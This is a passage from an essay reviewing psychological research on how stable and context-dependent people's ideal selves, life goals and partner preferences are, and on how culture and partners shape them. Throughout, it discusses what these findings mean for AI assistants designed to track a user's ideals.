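These correlations are high for such a long time, only a little below those for the same people's personality traits, which averaged .55 from 18 to 40. The correlations also vary a lot between goals. Economic goals were among the most stable during college and the least stable by midlife, so a student's wish to be rich predicts what she will want at graduation fairly well, but not what she will want at 40.

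Life goals differ somewhat from ideal selves. Wanting to have children is a wish about one's circumstances, while wanting to be a patient parent is a wish about oneself, and one kind of wish may last longer than the other. Some life goals, such as the aesthetic goal of being creative, are closer to ideal selves. The sample was also unusual, since everyone had been admitted to Berkeley and half earned more than $97,000 a year at the follow-up.

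On average, people rated every kind of goal as less important at 40 than at 18, though the declines were mostly small. Atherton and colleagues point out that people may give up goals that no longer fit their lives, miss the age at which they could have achieved them, or achieve them. Someone who no longer lists patience among her ideals may have stopped caring about it, or may have become patient. An assistant comparing her old and new answers would need to ask about her actual self to know which.

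Goals also tended to change along with personality. People whose openness to experience rose relative to others' also tended to rise relative to others in their aesthetic goals (the two changes correlated at .43), and changes in conscientiousness correlated with changes in family goals at .53. Perhaps people grew into what they were aiming for, or perhaps they adjusted their aims to suit the people they had become, as Marta did after an assistant reassured her, though here no assistant was involved. The correlations between the changes can't distinguish these explanations.

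### Ideal partners over thirteen years

In *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences*, Driebe, Stern and colleagues (2023) measured people's ideals for a partner, not for themselves. In 2006, 382 single people in a Berlin speed-dating study rated how important 58 characteristics were in an ideal partner. About 13 years later, 204 of them gave usable answers in a follow-up. The researchers grouped the characteristics into eight dimensions, such as warmth, intelligence and status.

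The average rank-order correlation was .42, ranging from .31 for warmth to .47 for both status and adventurousness. A correlation of .42 leaves a lot of room for change. If ratings follow a bell-shaped distribution, then of two people picked at random, the one who cared more about a quality in 2006 would still care more about it in 2019 roughly 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The profile correlation, which compares each person's pattern of priorities at the two times, was much higher at .73. But people can score well on this measure without having lasting ideals of their own. Nearly everyone wants a warm partner more than a rich one, so any two strangers' profiles will look fairly similar, as will one person's profiles 13 years apart.

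The invented figures below show how much this can matter. The number in brackets is the difference between Jonas's rating and the average person's.

| | Average person, both years | Jonas in 2006 | Jonas in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 4.5 | 5 (+0.5) | 4 (−0.5) |
| Intelligence | 3.5 | 3 (−0.5) | 4 (+0.5) |
| Humour | 2.5 | 2 (−0.5) | 3 (+0.5) |
| Status | 1.5 | 2 (+0.5) | 1 (−0.5) |

In 2006 Jonas cared more than most people about warmth and status, and in 2019 he cared less than most about both. All his differences from other people reversed, so the correlation between his 2006 and 2019 differences is −1. Yet his ordinary profile correlation is .67, because he still ranks warmth near the top and status at the bottom.

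Driebe and colleagues removed the average person's profile by a similar method, using regression instead of subtraction, and correlated what was left. This distinctive profile correlation was .53. So people kept a good part of what was peculiar to them, but part of the .73 came from tastes they shared with everyone else.

Which of the two figures matters to an AI developer depends on what the assistant is for. To choose between warmth and status on Jonas's behalf, the assistant only needs his overall ranking, so the higher figure applies. But it could have guessed most of that ranking without knowing anything about him. The argument for building a personal model of someone's ideals rests on how those ideals differ from other people's, and these differences are less stable. Khambatta and colleagues found something similar with news articles, where one recommendation for everybody did nearly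 as well as a personalised one.

Some of the apparent change is also measurement error. When other researchers retested ideal partner preferences after only three weeks, too soon for many people to have changed their ideals, the correlation was .85. Dividing the 13-year correlation of .42 by .85 to correct for this error gives a rough estimate of .49. The average for life goals from 18 to 40, which already allows for measurement error, is also .49. The exact match is a coincidence, since the two studies used different questionnaires, but both suggest that about half of what distinguishes people's ideals on such scales persists into middle age, if the correlation is read loosely as a proportion.

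Ideals seem to be less stable among people who become parents or intend to. Among people who had no children in 2006, the average rank-order correlation was .32 for those who had since become parents or intended to, and .54 for those who still had none and did not intend to have any. The researchers had expected parents' views on status and money to shift, and the correlations for those ideals were also lower (.37 against .60). They had not predicted the lower correlations for warmth, intelligence, creativity and humour.

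The study may exaggerate the change. All the participants were single in 2006, but nearly two-thirds had partners by 2019. The second questionnaire told those with partners to set their current partner aside, which may be hard to do. It also asked specifically about a committed, long-term partner, so some differences between the two sets of ratings may come from the change of question.

### Whether people notice

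Driebe and colleagues also asked participants how they thought their ideals had changed. The researchers first showed them the date of their original answers and had them fill in a calendar of where they had lived, what jobs they had held and who they had been with. Even with that help, the correlation between perceived change and the change in their ratings averaged only .20.

People judged some changes much more accurately than others. They could tell fairly well whether family had become more important to them (.45), perhaps because having a child is an obvious change. They had almost no idea how their views on a partner's intelligence had changed. They thought status and money had come to matter less to them, but on average their ratings had gone up. For every dimension except family, about half the participants thought they hadn't changed at all.

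People may be poor at predicting how much their ideals will change. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. People at any age tended to predict less change than people ten years older reported, so they seemed to believe they had already done most of their changing.

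These reports of past change come from memory, so the older group may have exaggerated how much they had changed. If they did, the younger group's predictions could be right. The low correlation in Berlin gives this objection some support because it shows how badly people can remember what they used to want. However, the many participants who perceived no change at all were not exaggerating it.

Another objection is that a person may be sure her priorities will shift in the next ten years without knowing which way. If a researcher asks her to fill in the questionnaire as she expects to in ten years, her best guess for each item may be her present answer. Her predictions will then wrongly suggest that she expects no change.

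People sometimes expect their ideals to change. Driebe and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 104 students predicted that during college a partner's personality would come to matter more to them and appearance less. Comparisons between age groups matched that prediction in a sample with a wide range of ages, but not among students. The change the students predicted may therefore happen, but not during college.

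A user's own view of how her ideals have changed is weak evidence for an assistant to rely on. This is a problem for Lang's adviser, which asks users who disown an old ideal to explain what changed. A user who has had a child can probably give a good answer, but one who has slowly come to care more about status may sincerely deny the change. In that case, the adviser would do better to look at what she said five years ago.

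### When to ask again

Together, the retests give some idea of how fast a record of someone's ideals goes out of date. The table combines the new results with earlier ones that Driebe and colleagues and Atherton and colleagues collected. All are rank-order correlations.

| Time between answers | Ideal partners | Life goals |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | .85 | |
| 3 months | .82 | |
| 5 months | .65 | |
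| 1 year | | .70 to .89 |
| 2 years | | .40 to .64 |
| 27 months | .55 | |
| 3 years | .51 in one study, .35 in another | |
| 4 years | | .63 |
| 13 years | .42 | |
| 22 years | | .49 |

The figures don't fall smoothly because they come from different groups and questionnaires, and only some researchers corrected for measurement error. But for ideal partners, most of the decline seems to come in the first two or three years. These studies alone can't show whether ideal selves change in the same way, but if they do, an assistant should ask about them more often at the beginning than later.

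It would make sense for the assistant to ask a second time after a few weeks. Few ideals will have changed by then, so a very different answer would suggest that the user's ideal was vague or that she had misunderstood the question. The respondent who wrote that she wanted to be "less selfless" might well have written something clearer the second time. The assistant could ask again at around six months and then once a year. It could ask less often if the answers keep agreeing, and sooner if the user has a child or falls seriously ill.

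The assistant could have the user describe her ideal from scratch, then show her the earlier description and ask about the differences. This is better than asking "Have your ideals changed?", because people in Berlin noticed little of the change in theirs. The assistant should also ask whether she hopes for anything new. If it only asks her to confirm her old hopes, she could confirm them all and leave out the one that now matters most.

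The harm from relying on out-of-date ideals also varies. A news recommender that is six months behind will suggest a few unwelcome articles. Someone who retrains as a nurse because she wants to help people relies on that goal for four years. Goals of this kind correlated at .63 over the four years of college. On the same bell-shaped assumption as before, if she cared more about helping people than a randomly chosen classmate did at the start, there is about a 72% chance that she will still care more than that classmate at the end. That is good enough to justify starting the course, but an assistant that helps her enrol should ask about her goal again before each year's fees are due.

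## How far stated ideals depend on the situation and the question

An assistant that asks its user about her ideals every year may get the same answer partly because it always asks in the same way. The researchers who tracked people's life goals and what they wanted in an ideal partner mostly repeated their questionnaires, so their figures can't show whether people would have answered differently later the same day, in another place or to another question.

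Nadia, an invented ward manager with two young children, says at the hospital that she hopes to become firmer with staff who arrive late. At home that evening, she says she hopes to become gentler. She would tell an assistant built into her work software only about wanting to be firmer, however often it asked.

### What comes to mind

Psychologists can explain this with the working self-concept, the part of a person's self-knowledge that is active at a given moment. People know far more about themselves than they can think about at once, so they recall only some of it in each setting. Both of Nadia's hopes may have been in her memory all day, which Higgins calls being "available", even though only one at a time was "accessible".

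If that is all that happens, an assistant could collect Nadia's ideals by asking in several settings. But the psychologist Daphna Oyserman and her coauthors Elmore and Smith argue in *Self, Self-Concept, and Identity* (2012) that people construct their identities in the moment, including the person they wish to become. On this view, Nadia's memory may not hold a complete set of ideals for the assistant to collect, though her motivation to use some idea of herself to make sense of things lasts. In *An identity based motivation framework for self regulation* (2017), Oyserman and colleagues call the stability of identity "a useful illusion", because people choose more easily when they feel they know who they are.

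Some of the evidence comes from priming, in which researchers bring an idea to mind without pointing out its influence. Reading a paragraph full of "I" and "me", or of "we" and "us", can change whether people describe themselves mainly by their own traits or by their relationships. In one experiment, people primed with either kind of pronoun saw a page of 64 unrelated objects. Both groups remembered the objects equally well, but the "us" group remembered better where each one was. These findings about self-descriptions and memory make it plausible that pronouns also affect which ideals people mention, but they don't test it.

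*The Context-Sensitive Future Self* (Oyserman, Destin and Novin, 2015) argues that an imagined future self motivates people only when it fits their situation. In each of its four experiments, according to the supplemental materials, students read a slanted account of college and wrote about either a positive or a negative future self. The experiments bear on whether a hope leads to effort, but they can't show that the reading changed anyone's hopes, because the researchers chose which kind of self each student wrote about. Whether a hope leads to effort also matters to an assistant, since Nadia might sincerely hope to be firmer and find that the hope motivates her only at work.

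Setting can also affect how people interpret difficulty. Oyserman and Destin (2010) propose that people take difficulty as a sign that an action is important when it fits the identity they have in mind, and as a sign that it is "not for people like me" when it doesn't. A student nurse who fails an exam might therefore tell her AI assistant that nursing was never for her, then say the opposite after a good day on the ward. In an abstract listed by USC Dornsife, Burbidge and Oyserman (2026) treat these interpretations as partly a lasting trait and partly a response to the moment.

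The long-term studies are some evidence against the stronger claim that people make up their ideals entirely afresh, since life goals at 18 correlate at .49 with life goals at 40. Oyserman could reply that people live in similar circumstances for years and so keep constructing similar ideals. An assistant may be able to rely on these reconstructed ideals almost as much as on ideals stored in memory, until a new job or a move abroad changes the person's circumstances.

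### Shifting self-views by priming

People who want to be different may be easier to influence. In *Wanting to Be Different Predicts Nonmotivated Change*, DeMarree, Rios and colleagues (2016) reasoned that such people hold conflicting ideas about themselves, so they more easily mistake an idea that has just come to mind for a fact about themselves. They tested this in three experiments. The last two columns of the table show how far priming moved the average answer, in scale points, for people with a large or small gap between their actual and desired selves.

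| What the researchers primed | What they measured | Large gap | Small gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words, each following a flash of "I", "me" or "myself" too brief to notice | Self-esteem at that moment | +0.42 | −0.25 |
| Words associated with old age | Agreement with traditional opinions | +0.26 | −0.24 |
| Logos of discount shops | Preference for cheaper products | +0.94 | −0.02 |

In each experiment, priming had a more positive effect on people with larger gaps, and the difference was statistically significant. But only the +0.94 effect was clearly different from zero on its own. The shifts also didn't depend on what people wanted. Nobody in the second experiment wanted to be more like the stereotype of an old person, yet those with large gaps tended to move towards it.

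These results concern the actual self and choices that may follow from it. In the second and third experiments, participants described their desired selves only before the priming. In the first, they described them about a week after it, and the gap between actual and desired self-esteem was no different in the primed group. DeMarree and colleagues also didn't create the gaps, so something that often accompanies a large gap, such as mixed feelings about oneself, might explain the results.

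Priming research also has a poor replication record. The words about old age came from a 1996 experiment in which John Bargh and colleagues reported that students walked more slowly after unscrambling sentences containing them. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated it with automatic timing and found no slowing, except when the experimenters had been led to expect it. Another classic experiment tested whether thinking about professors improves people's scores on a general knowledge quiz. When 23 laboratories repeated it in 2018, they found practically no effect. DeMarree and colleagues' old-age prime had no overall effect either. They relied on differences between groups that only just reached statistical significance, one of them in a sample of 54, so their results are weak evidence that a passing cue can change how people see themselves.

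An assistant may still change people's ideals, because asking direct questions and discussing the answers is a much stronger influence than a shop logo.

If the finding holds, it would matter for systems like Lang's, because people who feel far from their ideals are probably the most likely to want such an adviser. A few compliments might briefly make a user think she is more patient. The adviser would then record a smaller gap between her and her ideal, although neither her behaviour nor her ideal had changed.

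### How well the instruments agree

Even in the same setting, people's answers depend on the form of the question. In *Self-discrepancies*, Salih, Heubeck and colleagues gave 220 people both the free-listing Selves Questionnaire and a list of adjectives to rate. Scores from the two instruments correlated only moderately, while different gap scores from the same instrument correlated highly. The form of the question therefore seems to have affected people's scores more than which self it was about.

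*An instrument for evaluating the Self* (Bouvard, Carré and colleagues, 2024) reports a bigger disagreement, between two measures of how close people are to their ideal selves. In the study, 422 French-speaking adults, mostly young women, named up to six traits they wanted in their ideal selves and rated how much they already had each one, from 0 to 100%. They also rated how far they felt from their ideal overall, from 1 (very close) to 7 (very far). The correlation between the two measures was −.10, where −1 would mean perfect agreement.

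On average, people rated how fully they had the traits they wanted at 76%, yet they rated their overall closeness to their ideal near the middle of the scale. Someone could be fairly patient, organised and kind and still feel far from her ideal because being timid bothers her so much. An assistant that averaged her trait ratings would conclude that she needed little help.

The scale's first study found closer agreement, which Bouvard and colleagues suggest may be due to differences between the samples. They also suggest that the trait ratings reflect a changeable state, while the overall rating reflects something more lasting. This second suggestion remains a guess because they surveyed people only once.

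Both measures concern the gap, not the ideal alone. When researchers ask people to rate the ideal itself using supplied adjectives, the answers are very consistent with one another. *The differential roles of shame and guilt* describes 403 Korean students who rated their ideal and actual selves on 22 pairs of opposites. Internal consistency was .95 for the ideal self and .88 for the actual self, which implies an average correlation between items of roughly .46 and .25, respectively. So students who strongly wanted one good quality tended to want the others too.

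This makes the total score reliable but gives little information about how one student's ideal differs from another's. It also fits Fairchild's suspicion that people describe a socially approved stereotype.

Specialised questionnaires have similar problems. In *The validation crisis in the L2 motivational self system tradition*, Al-Hoorie, Hiver and In'nami (2024) gave 384 Korean school students 18 scales used to study motivation for learning languages, including one that measures the "ideal L2 self", the second-language speaker a student hopes to become. Several scales with different names were hard to tell apart statistically. Other researchers dispute how much of the field's work this undermines.

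None of these studies compared what the same people say to different audiences or in different moods. If Nadia knows her employer can read the assistant's records, she may say she hopes to be more hard-working. After a bad night, she may hope only to be calmer. The most useful experiment would have people describe their ideals twice in one day, once at work and once at home, with half of them believing their manager would see the answers.

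### Hopes and duties

A person asked who she would like to be may answer with who she thinks she ought to be. The usual test is whether people who feel far from their ideal selves also feel far from their ought selves, and they generally do. Bak found a correlation of .62 between the two distances among his Polish students. García-Arch, Korn and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Self-utility distance as a computational approach to understanding self-concept clarity*, had 323 people rate the same 50 adjectives for their actual, ideal and ought selves, and for how useful each trait was in their present lives. The gaps between the actual-self ratings and each of the other three sets correlated at .71 to .78.

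These figures exaggerate how alike ideals and oughts are, because both gaps start from the same actual self. A man who thinks badly of himself will fall short of his hopes and his duties even if the two have nothing in common. The standard deviations of Fairchild's students' scores, 18.0 for the actual self and 9.5 for the ideal, give an idea of how large this effect can be. Suppose their ought scores had also varied by 9.5, and that all three kinds of score were completely unrelated. If each gap is the standard minus the actual self, the correlation between the two gaps would be:

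18.0² / (18.0² + 9.5²) = 324 / 414.25 ≈ .78

This comparison is only rough, because García-Arch and colleagues averaged absolute distances across adjectives. But a correlation of .78 between gaps needn't mean that people want to be exactly what they think they should be.

What people write is more informative. Bouvard and colleagues also asked for the traits that friends and relatives think the participant ought to have, and sorted all the answers into categories. The same 14 categories covered both lists, but some were more common in one list than in the other.

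| Wanted trait | Mentions per 100 people, own ideal | Mentions per 100 people, friends' and relatives' expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 109 | 72 |
| Warm | 87 | 119 |
| Intellectually curious | 42 | 15 |
| Leader | 42 | 22 |
| Funny | 40 | 39 |
| Creative | 32 | 8 |

People seem to separate their own hopes from what others ask of them, though the difference is mostly in emphasis. They mentioned creativity four times as often when describing their own hopes. But the comparison changes both whose view is described and whether it concerns hopes or duties, so it can't show how well people separate their hopes from their own sense of duty.

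Other wordings of the question might bring out other differences. *The Fantasy, Ideal, and Ought Selves* (Bybee et al., 1997) analysed 81 people's descriptions of all three selves and linked the ought self to helping others and to achievement. An assistant could ask Nadia who she would be if anything were possible, then who she hopes to be, and then who she feels obliged to be. It would then be more likely to notice when she describes a duty as a hope.

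### What people do not want to be

People may find it easier to describe the self they dread becoming than their ideal self. Ogilvie (1987) argued in *The undesired self* that the undesired self is more concrete than the ideal because people base it on experience. Someone who has screamed at a child in a supermarket knows exactly what she never wants to be again, but may have only a vague idea of perfect patience. Ogilvie also found that people's distance from their undesired self predicted their life satisfaction better than their distance from their ideal self.

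Bak's data give some support for treating wanted and unwanted selves separately. He compared two statistical models of how people's self-guides are organised. One divided wanted from unwanted selves first, and then hopes from duties, and it fitted the data well. The model that made these divisions in the reverse order fitted badly. Students who felt far from their ideals also tended to feel closer to their undesired selves. This correlation was moderate, with an absolute value of .45, and stronger than in the earlier studies he reviewed.

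Ideals can be concrete too if the question allows it. Grodkiewicz (2007), in a doctoral thesis that Ogilvie supervised, asked a large sample of adults to describe themselves "at my best" and "at my worst" in their own words. Most described the ideal as past, present or future success in a role, such as being a good parent, rather than as a set of traits, and most described the undesired self as failure in a role. The phrase "at my best" probably encouraged them to think of actual occasions. "Who would you like to be?" might have produced more adjectives.

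### Ideals that belong to a role

Grodkiewicz's results suggest a defence of stated ideals. If people think of their ideals as ways of being good at particular roles, Nadia doesn't contradict herself by wanting to be firm as a manager and gentle as a mother, and she could hold both ideals for twenty years. To answer a questionnaire about how firm she would ideally be "in general", she has to pick one role or average the two.

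In a similar example from García-Arch and colleagues, independence may help someone who works remotely on projects of her own choosing but hold her back in a company that rewards teamwork. She could reasonably want to be more independent in the first job than in the second. Oyserman and colleagues regard this kind of flexibility as a strength of the self.

An assistant can test this defence by asking about each role more than once. The invented ratings below, from 1 to 10, show how firm Nadia and her colleague Piotr would ideally be.

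| | Nadia | Piotr |
|---|---|---|
| At work, Monday and Thursday | 9, 8 | 9, 4 |
| At home, Monday and Thursday | 3, 4 | 3, 8 |
| Average of all four ratings | 6 | 6 |
| Average for each role | Work 8.5, home 3.5 | Work 6.5, home 5.5 |
| Typical error if the assistant stores one average | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Typical error if it stores an average for each role | 0.5 | 2.5 |

If the assistant had asked only on Monday, Nadia and Piotr would have looked identical. Thursday's answers show that Nadia's ideal depends on her role, so storing it by role removes most of the error. Piotr's answers vary just as much, but not by role. His mood may explain the variation, or he may have no settled view. Storing his ideal by role would make his record look more precise without making it more accurate.

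Even for Nadia, the assistant must recognise which role she is in. If it uses the wrong entry, its typical error rises to 5 points. Storing her ideals by role still serves her better than a single average as long as the assistant picks the wrong entry less than about 44% of the time. But some of those mistakes could be serious, such as helping her write a stern message to a tearful son because she is using her work computer.

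New roles cause a different problem. If Nadia's father falls ill and she starts caring for him, the assistant has no entry for her as a carer. It would do better to ask her than to borrow from the nearest role, because she might want to be gentle with him, as she is with her children, or firm about his medicines, as she is with her staff.

Some decisions involve two roles at once. The assistant may know exactly what kind of manager and what kind of mother Nadia wants to be, but still not know which role she would put first if her daughter's school play fell on a night when the ward was short of staff. Her answer might also depend on whether she was asked at the hospital or at home.

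## How culture and other people's expectations shape ideals

Nadia's idea of a gentle mother probably comes partly from her own mother, and her idea of a firm manager partly from managers she has worked for. If most ideals have similar origins, an assistant that serves a user's ideals is partly serving the people and institutions that supplied them. That would weaken the argument that a stated ideal gives an AI a standard that comes from the user.

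In *The Possible Selves of Diverse Adolescents*, Oyserman and Fryberg (2006) reviewed research on African American, Asian American, Latino, Native American and white teenagers. They trace a teenager's possible selves to her past successes, to what parents and other important people think she should become, and to her own values, which she has also learned from others. Role models, media images and stereotypes also give her ideas about what "people like me" can be. African American teenagers in Detroit sometimes included loyalty to their group in their hopes, such as "Become a proud Black woman".

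In a study from Northern Ireland that the review describes, girls who did very well at school were less likely than equally successful boys to imagine themselves in a career. They more often pictured raising children, or having a job that would fit around a home. In interviews with girls aged 17 to 19 in rural British Columbia, fewer than 10% mentioned an occupation among their hopes and fears for adult life. The girls spoke instead of relationships, possessions and personal qualities, such as being "someone people can like and trust".

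Oyserman and Fryberg think a shortage of role models explains some of these patterns. They also warn that many of the studies were small, covered a single ethnic group or asked about different periods of the future, so the review can't give a reliable estimate of how much groups differ. The best evidence that surroundings matter comes from a brief small-group programme for African American middle-school pupils. The following year, participants described more possible selves about doing well at school than pupils who had not taken part. A larger trial found the same result and linked the new possible selves to better grades and less depression. A separate mentoring scheme had no such effect.

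### Ideals in Kyoto and Vancouver

In a study published in 1999, the psychologists Steven Heine and Darrin Lehman compared 161 students in Kyoto with 241 in Vancouver, of whom 151 had Asian family backgrounds and 90 had European ones. They asked the students how accurately statements such as "I am extremely attractive" described them, on a scale from 1 to 6, and how accurately matching statements described the person they would ideally like to be. The statements covered 20 traits that other students in Japan and Canada had rated as important for success.

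The Kyoto students felt further from their ideals than the Vancouver students of European heritage did. The average gaps were 1.49 and 1.20 points, a difference of about half a standard deviation. But the gap was less strongly correlated with depression in Kyoto (.30) than in Vancouver (.53). Heine and Lehman suggest that Japanese culture encourages people to look for their own shortcomings so that they can improve and keep the approval of others. An assistant would therefore learn less about a user's mood from a wide gap in Kyoto than in Vancouver.

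An AI that serves ideals also needs to know which traits people want most. Heine and Lehman ranked the traits from 1 (most wanted) to 20 by each group's average ideal rating. The table shows the ranks for some of them.

| Trait | Kyoto | Vancouver, Asian heritage | Vancouver, European heritage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Decisive | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| Gets along with others | 7 | 3 | 4 |
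| Happy | 18 | 1 | 2 |
| Hard-working | 19 | 4 | 9 |
| Self-confident | 20 | 6 | 1 |

The full rankings correlate at .77 between the two Vancouver groups, but at −.17 between the Kyoto students and the Vancouver students of European heritage. An assistant that knew only what the Canadian students wanted could not have predicted what the Kyoto students ranked highest.

Some of the difference may come from the wording. The researchers asked about being "extremely" self-confident to stop everyone from choosing the top rating, but that may sound more like arrogance in one language than in another. Rankings can also make small differences between averages look large. Still, the result fits other evidence that cultures value self-regard differently. Heine, Lehman and colleagues, in *Is There a Universal Need for Positive Self-Regard?*, argue that much of Japanese culture is at odds with a drive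 to think well of oneself. Vaughan-Johnston et al. (2023), in *Comparing self-esteem discrepancies in Pakistan and Canada*, also conclude that cultures differ in how much they value self-esteem.

The Kyoto students' ideals often differed from what they thought their society rewarded. They rated getting along with others, dependability, adaptability and patience as the four most important traits for success in Japan, but these ranked 7th, 5th, 10th and 16th among their ideals. Across all 20 traits, the two rankings correlated at only .12, compared with .48 among the Vancouver students of European heritage.

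### How people want to feel

Researchers have gathered far more cross-cultural data on how people would ideally like to feel, which the psychologist Jeanne Tsai calls "ideal affect". These feelings are only one part of an ideal self, since a person can want a calm week without wanting to become a calmer person. But ideal affect is relevant to an assistant because it is linked to what people buy, which doctors they choose and whom they hire.

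Tsai expected European Americans to want excitement more, and calm less, than East Asians do. She reasoned that American culture encourages people to change their surroundings to suit themselves, which excitement helps them do, while East Asian cultures encourage people to adjust to others, which calm helps them do. Her early studies mostly supported this prediction. Tsai, Miao and colleagues (2007) recount that European Americans valued excitement more and calm less than Hong Kong Chinese did.

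Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on a much larger scale in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*. They combined 124 datasets from 2002 to 2023, in which 31,034 people rated how much they felt various emotions in a typical week and how much they would ideally like to feel them. The table compares 10,538 European Americans with 8,321 East Asians. The differences are in standard deviations, adjusted for how people use rating scales.

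| Feelings | Who wanted them more | Difference in wanting them | Difference in having them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited, enthusiastic, elated | European Americans | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Calm, peaceful, relaxed | European Americans | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Hostile, nervous, fearful | East Asians | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Dull, sleepy, sluggish | East Asians | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Neither group was keen to feel dull or hostile, but East Asians minded less. An assistant designed to maximize users' pleasant feelings and minimize their unpleasant ones would therefore suit European Americans better. In every row, the groups differed more in what they wanted to feel than in what they felt. This fits Tsai's view that culture has more influence on the feelings people want, and temperament on the feelings they have.

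Even so, the differences are too small for an assistant to guess what a user wants from her cultural background. If ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen European American would want excitement more than a randomly chosen East Asian only about 59% of the time. Broad categories also hide larger differences within them. South Koreans wanted excitement 0.85 standard deviations more than Japanese people did, well over twice the gap between European Americans and East Asians as a whole.

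The result for calm reversed Tsai's original finding. European Americans' average rating of how much they wanted to feel calm rose by about 0.009 points a year on a five-point scale, or 0.18 points over twenty years, while their wish for excitement stayed the same. Tsai and colleagues suggest that European Americans want calm more because they have come to feel worse, and cite financial crises, political conflict and social media as possible reasons. Different people answered each year, and the evidence that the trend differed between cultural groups was borderline, so this is only modest evidence that a population's ideals shifted.

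Children may pick up these preferences partly from pictures. Dave (2026) describes research that found more open, toothy smiles and fewer calm ones in American media than in Chinese media, including children's storybooks. The comparison doesn't show whether the pictures or the preferences came first, since publishers may print excited faces because parents already like them. If each influences the other, parents would pass their preferences on to the next generation through the books they buy.

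### People who move between cultures

Migration could show whether a new setting changes people's ideals. The Vancouver students of Asian heritage ranked the 20 traits much as their classmates of European heritage did. But their families came from several countries, and some had been in Canada much longer than others. The students of Asian heritage may have shared their classmates' ideals because they grew up among them, or because families who already admired Canadian ways were more likely to move there.

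Children of immigrants also learn from two cultures. In *Investigating Culture and Emotion*, Tsai (2024) recalls growing up aware that her parents differed from her European American friends' parents. In the 2025 meta-analysis, East Asian Americans' average wish for excitement was about two-thirds of the way from the East Asian average to the European American one. East Asian American university students mostly wanted the same feelings as their European American peers, while results from the wider community were more mixed.

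Emigration may even preserve an ideal that fades in the home country. In one of Tsai's early studies, Chinese Americans valued calm more than people in Hong Kong did. Tsai and colleagues suggest that immigrant parents may have passed on more traditional ideas than people in Hong Kong still held. If so, an assistant could be wrong about a migrant's ideals whether it updated them to match her new country or her old one.

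Other research on migrants does not measure whether their ideals change. The Scholar's Stage blog post *How Many Generations Until Immigrants Think Like the Rest of Us?* reproduces a comparison by Heine and Lehman of more than 4,000 students, ranging from Japanese who had never left Japan to Canadians of European descent. Self-esteem was higher in the groups with more exposure to North American culture, but self-esteem concerns the actual self rather than the ideal self. Another group of researchers followed 182 Chinese immigrant families in British Columbia for 18 months, but they studied whether falling short of an ideal made parents unhappier, rather than whether the ideal changed. To find out whether migration changes ideals, researchers would need to record people's ideals before they emigrate and again some years later, and do the same for similar people who stay.

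### Partners as sculptors

A single person can also influence how someone's ideal turns out. Stephen Drigotas, Caryl Rusbult and colleagues described one way this happens in *Close partner as sculptor of the ideal self* (1999). They called it the Michelangelo phenomenon, after Michelangelo's description of sculpting as releasing a figure hidden in the stone.

Suppose Nadia's husband, Adam, sees her as a gentle mother, or as someone who could become one. He acts on that view by asking her to settle the children's quarrels, or by making their packed lunches so that she isn't rushing everyone out of the door. This gives Nadia more chances to be gentle, and she gradually becomes gentler, whether or not Adam intends it.

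In four studies, Drigotas and colleagues found strong associations between how people's partners saw them, how their partners treated them and how far they moved towards their ideals. *The Michelangelo phenomenon and personal well-being* (2002) found that people in dating relationships also tended to be happier in themselves when their partners treated them in line with their ideals, and that relationship satisfaction did not explain the link. *The Part of Me That You Bring Out* (Rusbult, Kumashiro and colleagues, 2009) found in four further studies that people were better at bringing out the qualities their partners hoped to have when they had those qualities themselves.

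Associations like these can arise in other ways. A partner may see someone as gentle because she is already becoming gentler, and a person in a good mood may think well of both her partner and her own progress. Rusbult and colleagues ran an experiment in which people encountered a partner made to resemble their ideal selves. These people felt more capable of reaching their ideals, but that doesn't show that they changed.

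Psychologists distinguish this kind of support from other ways a partner might treat someone.

| Pattern | What Adam does | Standard he follows |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmation | Treats Nadia as the gentle mother she hopes to become | Her ideal |
| Verification | Treats her as the impatient mother she thinks she is | Her view of her actual self |
| Enhancement | Tells her she is the most patient mother in the city | A flattering picture of her |
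| Pygmalion | Treats her as the ambitious hospital director he would like her to be | His ideal for her |

The last pattern is named after Pygmalion, the sculptor in Greek myth who fell in love with his own statue. If Adam keeps leaving job advertisements on the table and praises Nadia only when she talks about promotion, she may well become more ambitious. But that brings her no closer to her own ideal of being gentle, and the longer hours may take her further from it. Both could benefit only where his ideal for her overlaps with her own.

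Nadia might also come to share Adam's ideal. If a researcher first interviewed her then, she would say that she hopes to run a hospital and that her husband treats her as someone who could. Adam would seem to be affirming her own ideal. To tell the two patterns apart, the researcher would need to know what Nadia wanted before Adam began treating her this way, just as one would need a user's history to tell whether an AI is tracking the user's ideals or steering them.

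### Asking whose hopes they are

An assistant that asks only "Who would you like to be?" leaves out the standpoints of parents and friends, which Higgins also asked about. This omission matters most for people who give more weight to duties towards others.

Mei, an invented accountant in Taipei, hopes to become more adventurous. Her parents want her to be dependable, and she agrees she should be, so she has lunch with them every Sunday. An assistant that knows only about her hope might book climbing trips for Sundays. When Mei keeps cancelling them, she is living up to a different self-guide. Lang's adviser, having never asked about that guide, might conclude that her will is weak and ask her what has happened to her sense of adventure.

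The Kyoto results suggest this could be a real problem. Someone who heard only the students' ideals would know that they wanted to be creative and decisive, but not that they thought success in Japan depended more on getting along with others and being patient. This evidence is indirect, though, because people can believe a trait brings success without feeling a duty to have it.

Two studies of Korean undergraduates also provide evidence against assuming that East Asians put their families' standards first. Researchers measured how far the students felt that they themselves, their families and their country fell short of what they ideally wanted. The students' well-being was most strongly linked to how far they felt they themselves fell short. An assistant that put Mei's parents first because she is Taiwanese would be relying on a stereotype.

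The assistant would do better to ask Mei what her parents hope for, whether she agrees, and whether she would choose time with them or climbing if she couldn't do both. She might answer that she keeps Sundays for her parents and Saturdays for climbing. Whether she agrees matters because, if she thinks her parents are wrong to want her to be so dependable, an assistant that held her to that ideal would be enforcing their standard.

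### Learned ideals

An ideal learned from other people can still be the user's own, just as a first language is. If learning an ideal from others made it unreal, nobody would have real ideals. Some cultures even encourage the wish to choose one's ideals independently more than others do.

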